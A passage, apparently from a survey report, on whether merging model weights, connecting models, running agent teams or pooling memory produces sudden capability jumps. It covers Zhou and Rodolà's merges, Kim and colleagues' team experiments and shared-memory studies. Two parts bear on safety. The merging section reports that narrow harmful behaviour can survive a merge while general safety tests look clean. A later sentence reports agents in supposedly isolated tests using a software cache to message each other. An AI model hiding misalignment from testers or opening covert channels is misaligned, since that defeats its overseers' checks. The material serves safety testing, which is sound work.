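Zhou and Rodolà then tried to get the same ability by merging the parents. They varied the mixing weights, used plain addition and TIES, and calculated the combinations closest to the joint oracle's weights. Every merge scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best one kept 84% of the joint oracle's skill at classification, which was part of the training, but only 53% of its skill at finding secret words.

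Suppose, for example, that a model has only three weights, and that training moves the first parent by $(1,0,0)$ and the second by $(0,1,0)$. Joint training moves the model by $(1,1,1.5)$. Any weighted sum of the parents' changes has the form $(a,b,0)$, so it cannot supply the 1.5 in the third position, and the closest it can get to the joint change is $(1,1,0)$. The squared length of the joint change is $1+1+2.25=4.25$, and that of $(1,1,0)$ is 2, or 47% of the total.

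The real models have vastly more dimensions, but the same calculation applies:

| Base model | Share of the joint change that two mixing weights can reproduce | Share with separate mixing weights for each part of the network | Cosine between the parents' changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 40% | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 33% | 0.04 |

A cosine near zero means that the parents' changes are almost at right angles, as in the example. The changes were therefore not cancelling each other out, and cancellation is the problem TIES was designed to solve.

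The 37% figure shows that no weighted sum can rebuild this particular joint oracle, but the geometry does not prove the result by itself. Many different settings of the weights can give a model the same ability, and a second joint training run might well end up far from the first. The low scores of all the merges tried are stronger evidence. TIES did no better than the others, even though it treats every weight separately and so is not strictly confined to weighted sums of the parents.

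Zhou and Rodolà also tested the part of the joint change that no weighted sum of the parents could reach. On its own, this part found none of the secret words. When they added it gradually to the closest weighted sum, the score rose from 9.7% to 23.7%, staying within 1.4 points of a straight line. The ability as a whole therefore showed no threshold, though answers to individual prompts may still have flipped suddenly, because the score is an average over 4,265 prompts.

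This is good but narrow evidence against a capability jump from merging. The experiments merged only adapters, and merging all of a model's weights might work differently. The finding about new abilities comes from one kind of oracle and one kind of test. Even the jointly trained oracle failed that test three times out of four.

### Merges that solve what neither parent could

Other researchers report merges that solve problems neither parent could solve, which at first sight contradicts Zhou and Rodolà. The strongest case is in *LoRA Soups* (2024), where Prabhakar, Li and colleagues trained one adapter on mathematics and another on programming, then merged them. They tested the models on 1,319 word problems with awkwardly large numbers. Each model had to write a short program, which a computer ran to get the answer. The base model solved 5.9% of the problems, the programming parent 8.0%,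 the mathematics parent 14.2% and the merge 21.1%.

The mathematics parent scored about 8 percentage points higher than the base model, and the programming parent about 2 points higher. If both parents could still solve every problem the base model solved, together they solved at most about 16% of the test. The merged model must then have solved at least 5% of the test that neither parent could solve.

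The merge also scored higher than joint training, which reached 18.8%. The 2.3-point lead is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Part of it also seems to come from the format of the answers, because the jointly trained model often failed to write a program at all, whereas the merges wrote one more than 99% of the time. Prabhakar and colleagues' method also included a little joint training, because it learned the mixing weights for each layer from a small sample of both parents' data. TIES and DARE, which had no such step, did worse than joint training.

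*Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (Ueda, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller gain. A merge of a finance model and a mathematics model averaged 38.9 on 18 financial tasks, against 36.5 for the better of the two original models. The team picked the best of nine mixing settings using the benchmark score itself, which somewhat inflates the merged model's result, and had no jointly trained model for comparison.

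The individual examples are more informative than the average. One question asked for the change in an investment from −$46 million to $20 million. The finance parent took the wrong figure from the table, and the mathematics parent turned to unrelated companies. The merged model found both figures and subtracted correctly to get 66. On the next question, about a percentage change in revenue, the mathematics parent correctly answered 79.5%, but the merged model added an unnecessary step and answered 0.81%.

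| Experiment | Best parent | Merges | Further or joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in Japanese (Akiba and colleagues) | 30.0% | 52.0–55.2% | 43.2% (one parent, fine-tuned) |
| Word problems by program (Prabhakar and colleagues) | 14.2% | 21.1% | 18.8% (joint) |
| Financial tasks (Ueda and colleagues) | 36.5 | 38.9 | not tested |
| Finding a secret word (Zhou and Rodolà) | 9.5% | 6.2–12.6% | 23.7% (joint) |

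The best explanation for these differing results is whether the parents had already learned the necessary skills. In the first three rows, each parent had learned part of what the task required, and merging preserves trained skills fairly well. Neither oracle had been trained to find secret words, and only training on both kinds of data had produced that ability. If this explanation is right, a tester can list what the available models have learned and ask which dangerous tasks need only a combination of those skills. However, the explanation rests on a handful of experiments, most of them on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

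Even with such a list, it is hard to predict how well a particular merge will work. Ueda and colleagues found that merged models improved more on their parents' average score when the parents' weights were more similar. But similarity did not predict whether a merge would beat its better parent, which is what matters for a jump. Larger models may merge more successfully. In *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (2026), the share of successful merges rose from 25.7% to 59.0% as the models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

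Each additional parent model seems to help less than the last, or to lower performance. When Ueda and colleagues added a Japanese model to their finance and mathematics merge, the average score fell from 38.9 to 37.8 with plain addition, and from 38.4 to 31.6 with TIES. Prabhakar and colleagues merged three adapters for three different prompt formats, and every merging method did worse than joint training. When Akiba and colleagues added irrelevant models to their pool, the score on Japanese mathematics fell from 50.0% with none to 48.4% with four and 40.8% with eight.

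*SuperAI* (2026) describes a method for merging models with different architectures, which ordinary merging cannot do, and applies it to as many as 15 specialists at once. The merged model's general knowledge declined as the number of specialists grew, though more slowly than with two earlier methods. Some forecasters imagine thousands of deployed copies merging what they have learned, far more than in any of these experiments.

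### Harmful behaviour that survives a merge

Merging can also pass on unwanted behaviour. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad advice may start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà merged two adapters with this problem, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. Whatever the mixing ratio, the merge kept between 83% and 96% of the parents' average broad misalignment. When they instead merged the medical adapter in equal parts with a harmless one, about 1% of the misalignment remained.

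With a smaller share of the harmless adapter, the broad misalignment faded faster than the narrow behaviour learned in training. One merge of Qwen2.5-14B that was 40% harmless adapter kept 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the bad medical advice. The narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of 28 such comparisons, and the broad misalignment survived significantly better in none. A language model judged the answers and agreed with a human on 90% of a sample of 62.

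The narrow behaviour seems more robust because the adapter stores it more redundantly. When Zhou and Rodolà deleted random parts of an unmerged adapter, more of the narrow behaviour survived than of the broad misalignment in all 30 comparisons.

A tester who merges a suspect model with harmless ones and then asks the merged model general questions may find nothing wrong, even though it still gives dangerous answers to medical questions. The merging method also matters. With only 10% of a harmless adapter, plain addition kept 85% of the broad misalignment in one model and TIES kept 48%, so two merges of the same parents can look quite different in a safety test.

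Merging with a harmless adapter sometimes removes both the broad misalignment and the narrow behaviour. One adapter for retrieving documents was strong enough to do this with a 10% share. A developer could not have predicted which of these outcomes would occur by testing only the parents.

### Training new connections between models

Developers can also keep both models intact and train a small network to pass information between them, instead of averaging their weights. This works even for models of different sizes. *LLM Augmented LLMs* (Bansal, Samanta et al., 2024) introduced an early example, CALM, which trains only the new layers that connect the two models. As both models process the same text, these layers translate the smaller model's internal activations into a form the larger model can use and select the relevant parts.

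Their most striking result comes from an artificial task. A small model memorised 25,000 made-up names, each paired with a number. A larger model could do arithmetic but had never seen the names. The task was to do arithmetic with the names, such as adding the numbers for two names and subtracting the number for a third name. Alone, the small model got 0.7% right and the large one 0.0%. Connected, they got 84.3% right, even though the training examples for the connection had covered only a fifth of the names.

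Few experiments of any kind show a larger jump over the separate parts. The jump was also predictable from how well each part did its own step. The small model could replace names with numbers correctly 98.1% of the time, and the large one could do the resulting arithmetic 73.7% of the time. If the errors are independent and the connection loses nothing, the pair should succeed about 72% of the time. It did somewhat better, perhaps because of the extra training.

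The gains on practical tasks were modest. For one programming benchmark, Bansal and colleagues connected a large general model that scored 16.4% with a small programming model that scored 19.5%, and the pair scored 22.5%. Training the large model further on the small model's programming data gave 24.3%. On a second programming benchmark, further training gave 43.0%, compared with 32.2% for the connected pair. But further training also made the large model worse at explaining code in words, while the connected pair kept that skill. Connecting models is useful here because it takes little compute and preserves existing skills, rather than because it reaches new levels of performance.

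*BTS* (2025) extended the idea by connecting several specialist models to one central model with 2.7 billion parameters. In some settings, the combined model beat every specialist on tasks that cross their fields.

In *The Bicameral Model* (Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu, 2026), two copies of a model with 0.5 billion parameters run side by side and read each other's activations at every token. Only the second copy can use a calculator. Accuracy on arithmetic rose from 36.2% for one copy alone to 96.5% for the best of 890 ways of wiring the two together. When the team bypassed the second copy but kept the trained connection, accuracy was 48.0%, so most of the gain came from the second copy and its calculator. However, the two setups did not have equal resources, because the single copy had no calculator. On a standard set of school word problems, where a calculator helps little, every wiring did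 worse than the single copy.

Connecting models from different families is harder still. In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) ran the first layers of one model, translated their output, and fed it into the remaining layers of a model with a different architecture. They chose a favourable pair that had the same number of layers and split text into tokens the same way. The combined models worked, but none matched the stronger parent on multiple-choice questions.

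All these methods need access to the internals of both models and a training run to connect them, and CALM also needs examples that draw on both models' skills. Users of a closed commercial model therefore can't make such a connection themselves. A developer who makes one can test the finished system before anyone else uses it, which isn't possible when agents meet for the first time over a network.

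## Experiments on agent teams with a fixed budget

When researchers hold prompts, tools and computation roughly constant, agent teams do about as well as single agents on average, but results differ greatly between tasks. In the largest experiment, one team structure raised the success rate by 81% on one benchmark, and another cut it by 70% on a different benchmark. Teams did best on tasks with parts that agents could do separately.

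Kim and colleagues released this experiment in December 2025. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a revised version as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

### Five structures on six benchmarks

The experiment covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and a team structure. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmarks involve answering financial questions about companies (Finance Agent), searching many websites (BrowseComp-Plus), doing office chores such as email and scheduling (WorkBench), fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified), working at the command line (Terminal-Bench), and crafting objects in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft).

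Each model worked alone and in the four kinds of team described earlier. The independent team had three agents, and the harness joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralised team, a coordinator checked the work of three agents for up to five rounds. In the decentralised team, three agents debated for three rounds and then settled on an answer. The hybrid team combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents.

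| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
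| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

These are averages over the models. The experiment's best-known figures, +80.8% and −70.0%, are relative changes. They correspond to a gain of 28 percentage points on Finance Agent and a loss of 40 points on PlanCraft.

Records of individual runs show why the two benchmarks differ so much. To craft a stone wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. In the centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Delegating the first two jobs was pointless, because looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory. On Finance Agent, by contrast, one agent could read regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator combined their findings.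 Google's models gained the most from this, with their score rising from 28% to 74%.

### How equal the budgets were

A 28-point gain would be a large superadditive effect if the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues report matching total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But their settings allow the single agent at most 10 steps, while the decentralised team's three agents could each take three steps per round for three rounds, or 27 in all. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the decentralised team 26.1. The single agent also had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as the centralised team, although their overall success rates were almost the same, which implies that the centralised team used about three times as many tokens.

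*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine studies of agent teams, rates these budgets as only approximately matched. In such cases, it counts a loss against the team if the single agent used no more resources than the team, but it credits a win to coordination only if the single agent used at least as many. By this rule, the losses on PlanCraft still count against the teams, but some of the gain on Finance Agent may come from extra computation, since a single agent given 27 steps might have read more filings.

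The same problem affects much of the earlier research. Many studies compare a team with one quick attempt by a single agent, instead of letting the single agent make several attempts and vote. In the audit, teams beat the quick attempt in 123 comparisons that also had a baseline with repeated attempts. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared against the stronger baseline. Teams were on average 4.2 points worse than baselines with repeated attempts or a matched budget.

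One of the audited studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how this happens. Across 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, five debating agents 71.5%, and a vote among the same five agents before they debated 74.7%. Debate appears to help when compared with a single attempt, but it used more computation than the vote and lowered the score.

### The 45% threshold

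Kim and colleagues' best-known finding is that teams tend not to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from an equation that they fitted to all 260 configurations. If $z$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average, the equation's estimate of the benefit from adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040-0.236\,z.$$

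This reaches zero at $z=0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, more agents make the predicted result worse.

The fit gives only weak support for the threshold. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the crossing point could lie some way to either side. The 0.236 is significant if all 260 configurations count as independent evidence ($p=0.004$), but they come from only six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues allow for this, $p$ rises to 0.105. The term for the single agent's success rate on its own remains significant and is positive, which mainly shows that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for a team.

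The individual scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench support the rule better. The best of the four teams beat the single agent in all nine cases where the single agent scored below 45%, but in only one of the nine where it scored 45% or higher. The rule therefore holds in 17 of 18 cases (94%).

The evidence that teams do harm above the 45% threshold is stronger than the evidence that they help below it. Each score is based on 20 tasks, and the best of four noisy team scores will usually beat a single agent's noisy score even if teams make no difference. With a true success rate near 25%, luck alone could give the best team an advantage of up to about 10 points. The observed advantage below the threshold averaged 14 points, which isn't much more. Above the threshold, the best team averaged 7 points below the single agent, even though picking the best of four scores favored teams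 there too.

A simple model of debate shows why such a threshold might exist. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability $a$, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $b$. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that if these probabilities stay constant, debate moves the agents' average accuracy towards

$$p^*=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

With $a$ at 20% and $b$ at 10%, $p^*$ is 67%. Agents that start at 50% accuracy rise to 55% after one round, while agents that start at 80% fall to 76% because they have more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. The threshold in this model depends on how readily agents change their answers, so there is no reason to expect it to be 45% everywhere.

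The threshold's main limitation for predicting jumps is that teams stop gaining when a single agent scores above it, but don't reliably gain when a single agent scores below it. Single agents scored between 32% and 35% on three of the six benchmarks, well below the threshold, yet the effect of using a team varied widely. Teams gained between 57% and 81% on Finance Agent, while the change ranged from a 35% loss to a 9% gain on BrowseComp-Plus and from a 19% loss to a 2% gain on Terminal-Bench.

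Whether a model is above the threshold also depends on the task. As models improve, they pass 45% on a given benchmark and teams stop being useful there, but harder tasks take its place. Tests for dangerous capabilities often use tasks that single agents mostly fail, and on those tasks the threshold gives the least reason to rule out gains from teams.

### What the fitted equation can predict

The full equation has a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations not used to fit it. Most of this has little to do with teamwork, because a version that includes only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360.

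The equation is better at predicting which structure will work best. It correctly identifies the best one in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But these held-out cases came from the same six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues also tried it on browsing tasks with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three. The threshold did better on these tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and gained only three points from the best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50%.

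In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". That seems right. Developers can use it to avoid building a useless team, but safety testers can't rely on it to show that a team will be no more capable than its members.

### Errors, checkers and tools

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are token-based estimates, from the records of each run, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not counts of wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often.

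The ordering still makes sense, because a coordinator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. Single agents overlooked something they had already established in roughly 16–25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised teams. But checking also creates problems. Misread messages and conflicting assignments affected 1.8% of centralised runs and 12.4% of hybrid runs, where agents communicated with both a coordinator and each other.

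The independent team did not take a vote, and Choi and colleagues found in their comparison that a vote can beat a debate. The team's poor results therefore don't show that running agents separately is a bad idea.

A third finding is that teams do worse on tasks with many tools. The proposed explanation is that dividing the budget leaves each agent too little to work out how to use them all. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The effect is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for there being only six benchmarks ($p=0.205$). WorkBench, which has the most tools (16), was one of the three benchmarks on which the decentralised team beat the single agent. The sign of the fitted term is also puzzling because, taken alone, the term lowers the predicted score of the most efficient systems, the single agents, on tasks with many tools.

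### How many agents a team is worth

Kim and colleagues mostly studied teams of three or four agents. They also tested larger teams of up to nine, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30 and proposed a formula for how much each extra agent adds. They named it after Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that each person pulls with less force in a group than alone.

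The formula extends the effective number of voters, which assumed that the correlation between voters stays fixed. Here the correlation can fall as the team grows, in proportion to $N^{-\beta}$, which gives

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+c\,(N-1)\,N^{-\beta}}.$$

The number $c$ sets how similar the agents' answers are, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that similarity falls as the team grows. If $\beta$ is zero, this is the earlier formula, and the effective size can't exceed $1/c$ agents. If $\beta$ is between zero and one, the effective size keeps growing as agents are added, but more and more slowly. At $\beta=0.25$, doubling the effective size of a large team takes 16 times as many agents. The effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents only when $\beta$ reaches one.

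In one case, copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters debated 1,017 word problems with awkward numbers. Each copy answered, read all the others' answers, and revised its own twice. The fit gave $c=0.57$ and a $\beta$ close to zero, so the ceiling is $1/0.57$, or about 1.75 agents. For a team of 30, the formula with $\beta$ at zero gives $30/(1+0.57\times29)=1.71$, and the measured value was 1.79.

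Effective size here means the variety of the team's answers, so a team split evenly between two answers has an effective size of two. When 30 copies revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's, their effective size was 6.1, more than three times that of the debaters. Much of the extra variety consisted of different wrong answers. The copies working alone were right on 28.2% of the problems, compared with 26.4% for the debaters and 10.0% for one copy answering once.

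Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran a placebo test, in which each copy read answers to unrelated problems before revising. The placebo teams kept almost exactly the same variety as the teams that revised alone. The gain over a single answer therefore seems to come from repeated attempts and revision, with the content of the other agents' messages adding little or nothing.

The formula makes sudden gains look unlikely in this kind of team. Parameters fitted to teams of two, three and five predicted the effective size of teams of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5.5%, and 6% to 12% for two other model families. A tester could therefore use a small pilot to estimate the effective size of a larger team of the same kind. But all the agents in these experiments had the same short question and no private information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages between such agents cannot add information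 about the answer, so they are only a way of using computation.

Mixing Qwen, Llama and Ministral models raised the ceiling on the word problems from about 1.8 agents to 2.9. Mixing helped less consistently when Kim and colleagues combined stronger and weaker models for web browsing. Decentralised mixtures scored 2 points higher than teams of only the stronger model, but centralised mixtures scored 12.6 points lower.

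### Teams built from one model

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams of one to eight copies of a model, giving the copies different personalities and areas of expertise. The copies spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first copy then wrote the answer. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters only got worse as copies were added. Models with 70 or 72 billion parameters often improved at first and then declined.

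Longer conversations, rather than larger teams, could have caused this decline, because models can lose track of long texts. To test this, Li and colleagues padded every conversation to the same length with neutral filler. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's abstract algebra score still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. The pattern also appeared in a different debate program, AutoGen, where algebra scores peaked at 75% with four or five agents and fell to 50% with six.

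The exact peaks are not very reliable because each subject had only 17 questions, each run three times. The fall from 73% to 65% amounts to four answers out of 51. The general conclusion of diminishing returns is safer, partly because this study did not hold the budget fixed. Token use grew roughly with the square of the number of agents, so the larger teams did worse despite using far more computation.

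The results for small models suggest that there may also be a lower threshold of ability that agents must reach before teamwork helps. That would matter for forecasting, because a new model could cross it and make teams useful for the first time. But Kim and colleagues' data don't fit a general rule of this kind. GPT-5 nano, one of their weaker models at software work, rose from 5% alone to 35% in a centralised team. Kim and colleagues also found no sign that success rates rise faster as models become more capable.

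### Networks of hundreds of agents

In an earlier study, *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), Qian, Xie and colleagues reported growth that looks more like a jump. Their system, MacNet, arranges agents in a network and passes work along its links. They ran it with more than a thousand agents and found that performance followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. They called the steep part "collaborative emergence" and suggested that it appears at smaller scales than the emergent abilities of single models.

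MacNet is now mainly of historical interest. Adding agents also added computation, so its logistic curve does not separate the effect of linking agents from the effect of doing more work on each task. Later researchers haven't always found the same curve. When Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted a logistic curve to the results of their small teams and used it to predict those of larger ones, the average error was 73%.

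Large networks can also fail almost completely. *AgentsNet* (2025) presents a benchmark that tests whether agents can solve problems such as electing a leader by messaging only their neighbours. The success of networks built from Gemini 2.0 Flash declined smoothly as they grew from 20 agents, and was near zero at 100. Electing a leader is harder among 100 agents than among 20, whereas MacNet's agents improved a shared piece of work, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the *AgentsNet* result shows that a thousand connected agents won't necessarily coordinate well.

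### Changing the rules and keeping the agents

A team's organisation can matter more than its size. In *Economy of Minds*, a project led from Harvard, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built teams that organise themselves through a market. The agents all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions. At each step, the agents whose instructions fit the situation bid in an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward the task gives for its action.

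Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3 and a verifier bids 5, and the verifier's action completes a task worth 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 3 from the executor, for a profit of 1. The executor receives 5 from the verifier, for a profit of 2, and the verifier collects the 10, for a profit of 5. If the task fails, the verifier loses 5 and the other two still profit. But a verifier that keeps losing goes bankrupt, and then nobody pays the executor for poor work. Credit for success thus passes back along the chain without a manager to assign it. Between tasks, the system makes altered copies of rich agents (exploitation) and replaces bankrupt ones with corrected versions (exploration).

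Qi and colleagues then removed these rules one at a time on a benchmark of financial questions:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| All rules | 52.5% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% |
| Without copying rich agents | 33.5% |
| Without replacing bankrupt agents | 26.0% |
| One agent with all the tools | 45.0% |

The same underlying model scored twice as high under the full rules as it did when bankrupt agents weren't replaced. The auctions contributed only 4.5 points. Most of the benefit came from the rules that improve the agents' instructions over time. A developer could perhaps also apply those rules to a single agent.

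Some of the project's other figures are less impressive than they look. On mathematics problems, the score of a team built from Llama 3.1 rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but to only 43.9% on average. One unrestricted agent scored 51.9%. The team's starting score was also artificially low, because Qi and colleagues had limited each agent to short outputs. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), written for Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports that the researchers have not yet compared their markets with single models on equal computing budgets.

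*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison between rules. All its agents used the same small Gemini model. At comparable cost, auctions produced higher accuracy than a model instructed to choose which agent acts next.

These experiments lend some support to the suggestion by Tomašev and colleagues that a better program for dividing up work could suddenly raise a network's capability. Inside the market, the improvement was gradual. The score on the financial questions dipped before it rose from 45% to 60% over 30 training tasks. But anyone with the same model can copy a good set of rules and instructions in minutes, and would then get the whole gain at once. Tests of the agents under the old rules would not have revealed this gain.

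### Larger budgets and longer tasks

Fixed budgets and short tasks may exclude the cases in which teams matter most. People use teams partly to spend a larger budget than one agent can use productively. Kim and colleagues estimate that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four agents, but a company with more money would raise the budget. A task that takes one agent seven turns can't overfill its context, so a team can't benefit from having several contexts.

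The debating teams studied by Bertalanič and Fortuna and by Li and colleagues used more computation as they grew, but their performance still levelled off or declined. At least for short questions, a larger computing budget does not help much when every agent has the same weights and the same information.

Comparisons at larger matched budgets disagree slightly about the benefit of teams, and none appears to show a capability jump. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that teams use computation more efficiently than single agents when both have well-chosen settings. The best method was mixture-of-agents, in which one instance reads several others' answers and writes a final one. Extra computation helped most on harder tasks, where using 15 to 20 times the budget of a single reasoned answer added 9 points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested mixture-of-agents on a set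 of difficult exam questions and found no advantage over a vote with equal tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams equal numbers of reasoning tokens on questions that require several facts in sequence, and the single agents did as well or better.

Splitting the information between agents removes the theoretical barrier but doesn't guarantee success. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent different evidence and found that debating agents beat a lower-budget group that did not communicate. The debating agents collectively had the evidence they needed, but they failed to combine it and still scored below random guessing among the four options.

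The part of the objection about long tasks remains largely unanswered. The closest evidence is in *WybeCoder* (2026), which studies programs that come with a mathematical proof that they work. With Gemini 3, several agents dividing the proof among themselves did much better than a single agent, but with GPT-5 and two Claude models they did worse. Single agents were especially efficient when computation was scarce. On larger sorting programs, the team kept improving its files over hundreds of model calls, though the paper describes this evidence as anecdotal.

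Kim and colleagues note that they did not test long tasks, and their models date from 2025 or earlier. Commercial agent teams already take on longer work than the study covered. A controlled test would need to give one agent and a team the same budget on tasks lasting days, then keep raising both budgets until either the agent or the team stopped improving.

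## Experiments with pooled memory and shared worlds

Agents that share a memory store can beat the same number of separate agents by a wide margin. In one experiment, teams of five solved a puzzle game 65% of the time, although single agents had failed all 64 attempts. But large gains have come mainly on tasks where agents can check whether a borrowed idea works. On other tasks, pooling has added little, and it lets mistakes spread.

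### How a shared memory store works

After a task, an instance writes down something worth keeping, such as "this website rejects dates with slashes". The harness saves the note outside the model, usually with a label or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning). When another instance starts a similar task, the harness computes an embedding for that task, finds the notes with the closest embeddings and adds their text to the context. The second instance reads the notes like any other text. Its weights stay the same, so a note has no effect unless the harness retrieves it.

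Designs differ mainly in how they organise the notes. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) uses several systems for comparison, including Mem0 and A-MEM. In Mem0, a language model extracts facts and decides whether to add each one or to update or delete an old entry. A-MEM links each note to related ones. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) tests one system that cuts conversations into small statements for later retrieval and another that keeps its notes in plain text files.

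Most of these memories belong to a single agent. *Memory as Asset* (2026) calls them silos because what one agent learns doesn't reach the others. They can still be useful. In *ReasoningBank* (2025), an agent that condensed its successes and failures into general strategies did better on later tasks and wasted less effort on repeated exploration.

*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems with several users, distinguishes between shared memory, private memory, and a hybrid that gives each agent both. In private memory, only the agent that wrote a note can read it.

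The right control for a shared store is a private one, because a gain over agents with no memory may come from having notes, not from pooling them. ShareMem, the system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), tidies each user's experience into local notes and then merges those into a pool for all users. The paper acknowledges that its comparison measures the local and shared notes together, so it can't show how much the sharing added.

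### Agents that did not know they shared a store

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test of shared against private memory. Four agents received short arithmetic tasks, and two of them held halves of the same problem. In one run, one of the pair had the number 861298 and the other had 659838, and each had to report the product of the two numbers' digit sums. Neither could see the other's number. An agent could list the entries in a memory store, read one, write one, or submit its answer. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents.

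The first agent saved its digit sum, 34, under the name C_B, and the second saved 39 under C_A. Both then listed the store's entries again, found and read the one they needed, and submitted 34 × 39 = 1,326. Each had the other's number about two minutes after the run began.

When the agents shared a store, both got the answer right in 49 of 50 runs. In a second version, which another researcher built from a written protocol, both were right in 47 of 50. With private stores and the same interface, they never both did. Theory predicts this jump when agents hold complementary facts.

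The effect of telling agents to "check your workspace again before submitting" would have been much harder to predict. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed that instruction, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. The agents looked in the store at the start, found it empty, and didn't look again. Models also varied in whether they wrote down intermediate results. But once another agent's entry was visible, they read it in 493 of 501 runs.

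A developer can connect agents without meaning to. In July 2026, agents in supposedly isolated tests used a software cache to post messages to each other. Testing one agent with an empty store would not reveal this risk.

### Sharing progress during a search

Splitting an arithmetic problem between agents is an artificial task. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) asked whether sharing also helps when every agent starts with the same information. Their agents worked on the same problem in separate contexts and shared a folder of findings, failed attempts and scores. They compared this setup with the best result from the same number of agents working without a shared folder.

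Most of the tests used ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Each game has six to ten levels, and an agent must clear all of them. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Task | Best of the separate agents | Connected team |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 games, three agents | 1.4% solved | 4.6% solved |
| All 25 games, five agents | 2.2% solved | 8.0% solved |
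| Game FT09, five agents | 39.9% | 100% |
| Game LP85, five agents | 0% | 65% |
| Packing shapes into a rectangle, four agents on Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| Smallest program that recognises handwritten digits, four agents on GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |

The last two results also beat the best previously published ones, which were 0.894 for the packing problem and 2,461 bytes for the digit program.

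A short calculation shows how sharing can have such a large effect. Suppose a game has $L$ levels and an agent gets past each with probability $p$. If $k$ agents play separately, at least one finishes with probability

$$1-(1-p^L)^k.$$

If they share every breakthrough, the team gets past a level whenever any member does, so it finishes with probability

$$\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]^L.$$

With seven levels and $p$ at 50%, a single agent has a 0.8% chance of finishing, and the chance that at least one of five separate agents finishes is 4%. Five connected agents have an 80% chance, because they can combine one agent's luck on level two with another's on level five. This advantage should grow with the number of levels, and it did. Five connected agents were 1.2 times as likely as five separate ones to get within five levels of the end, and 3.6 times as likely to finish.

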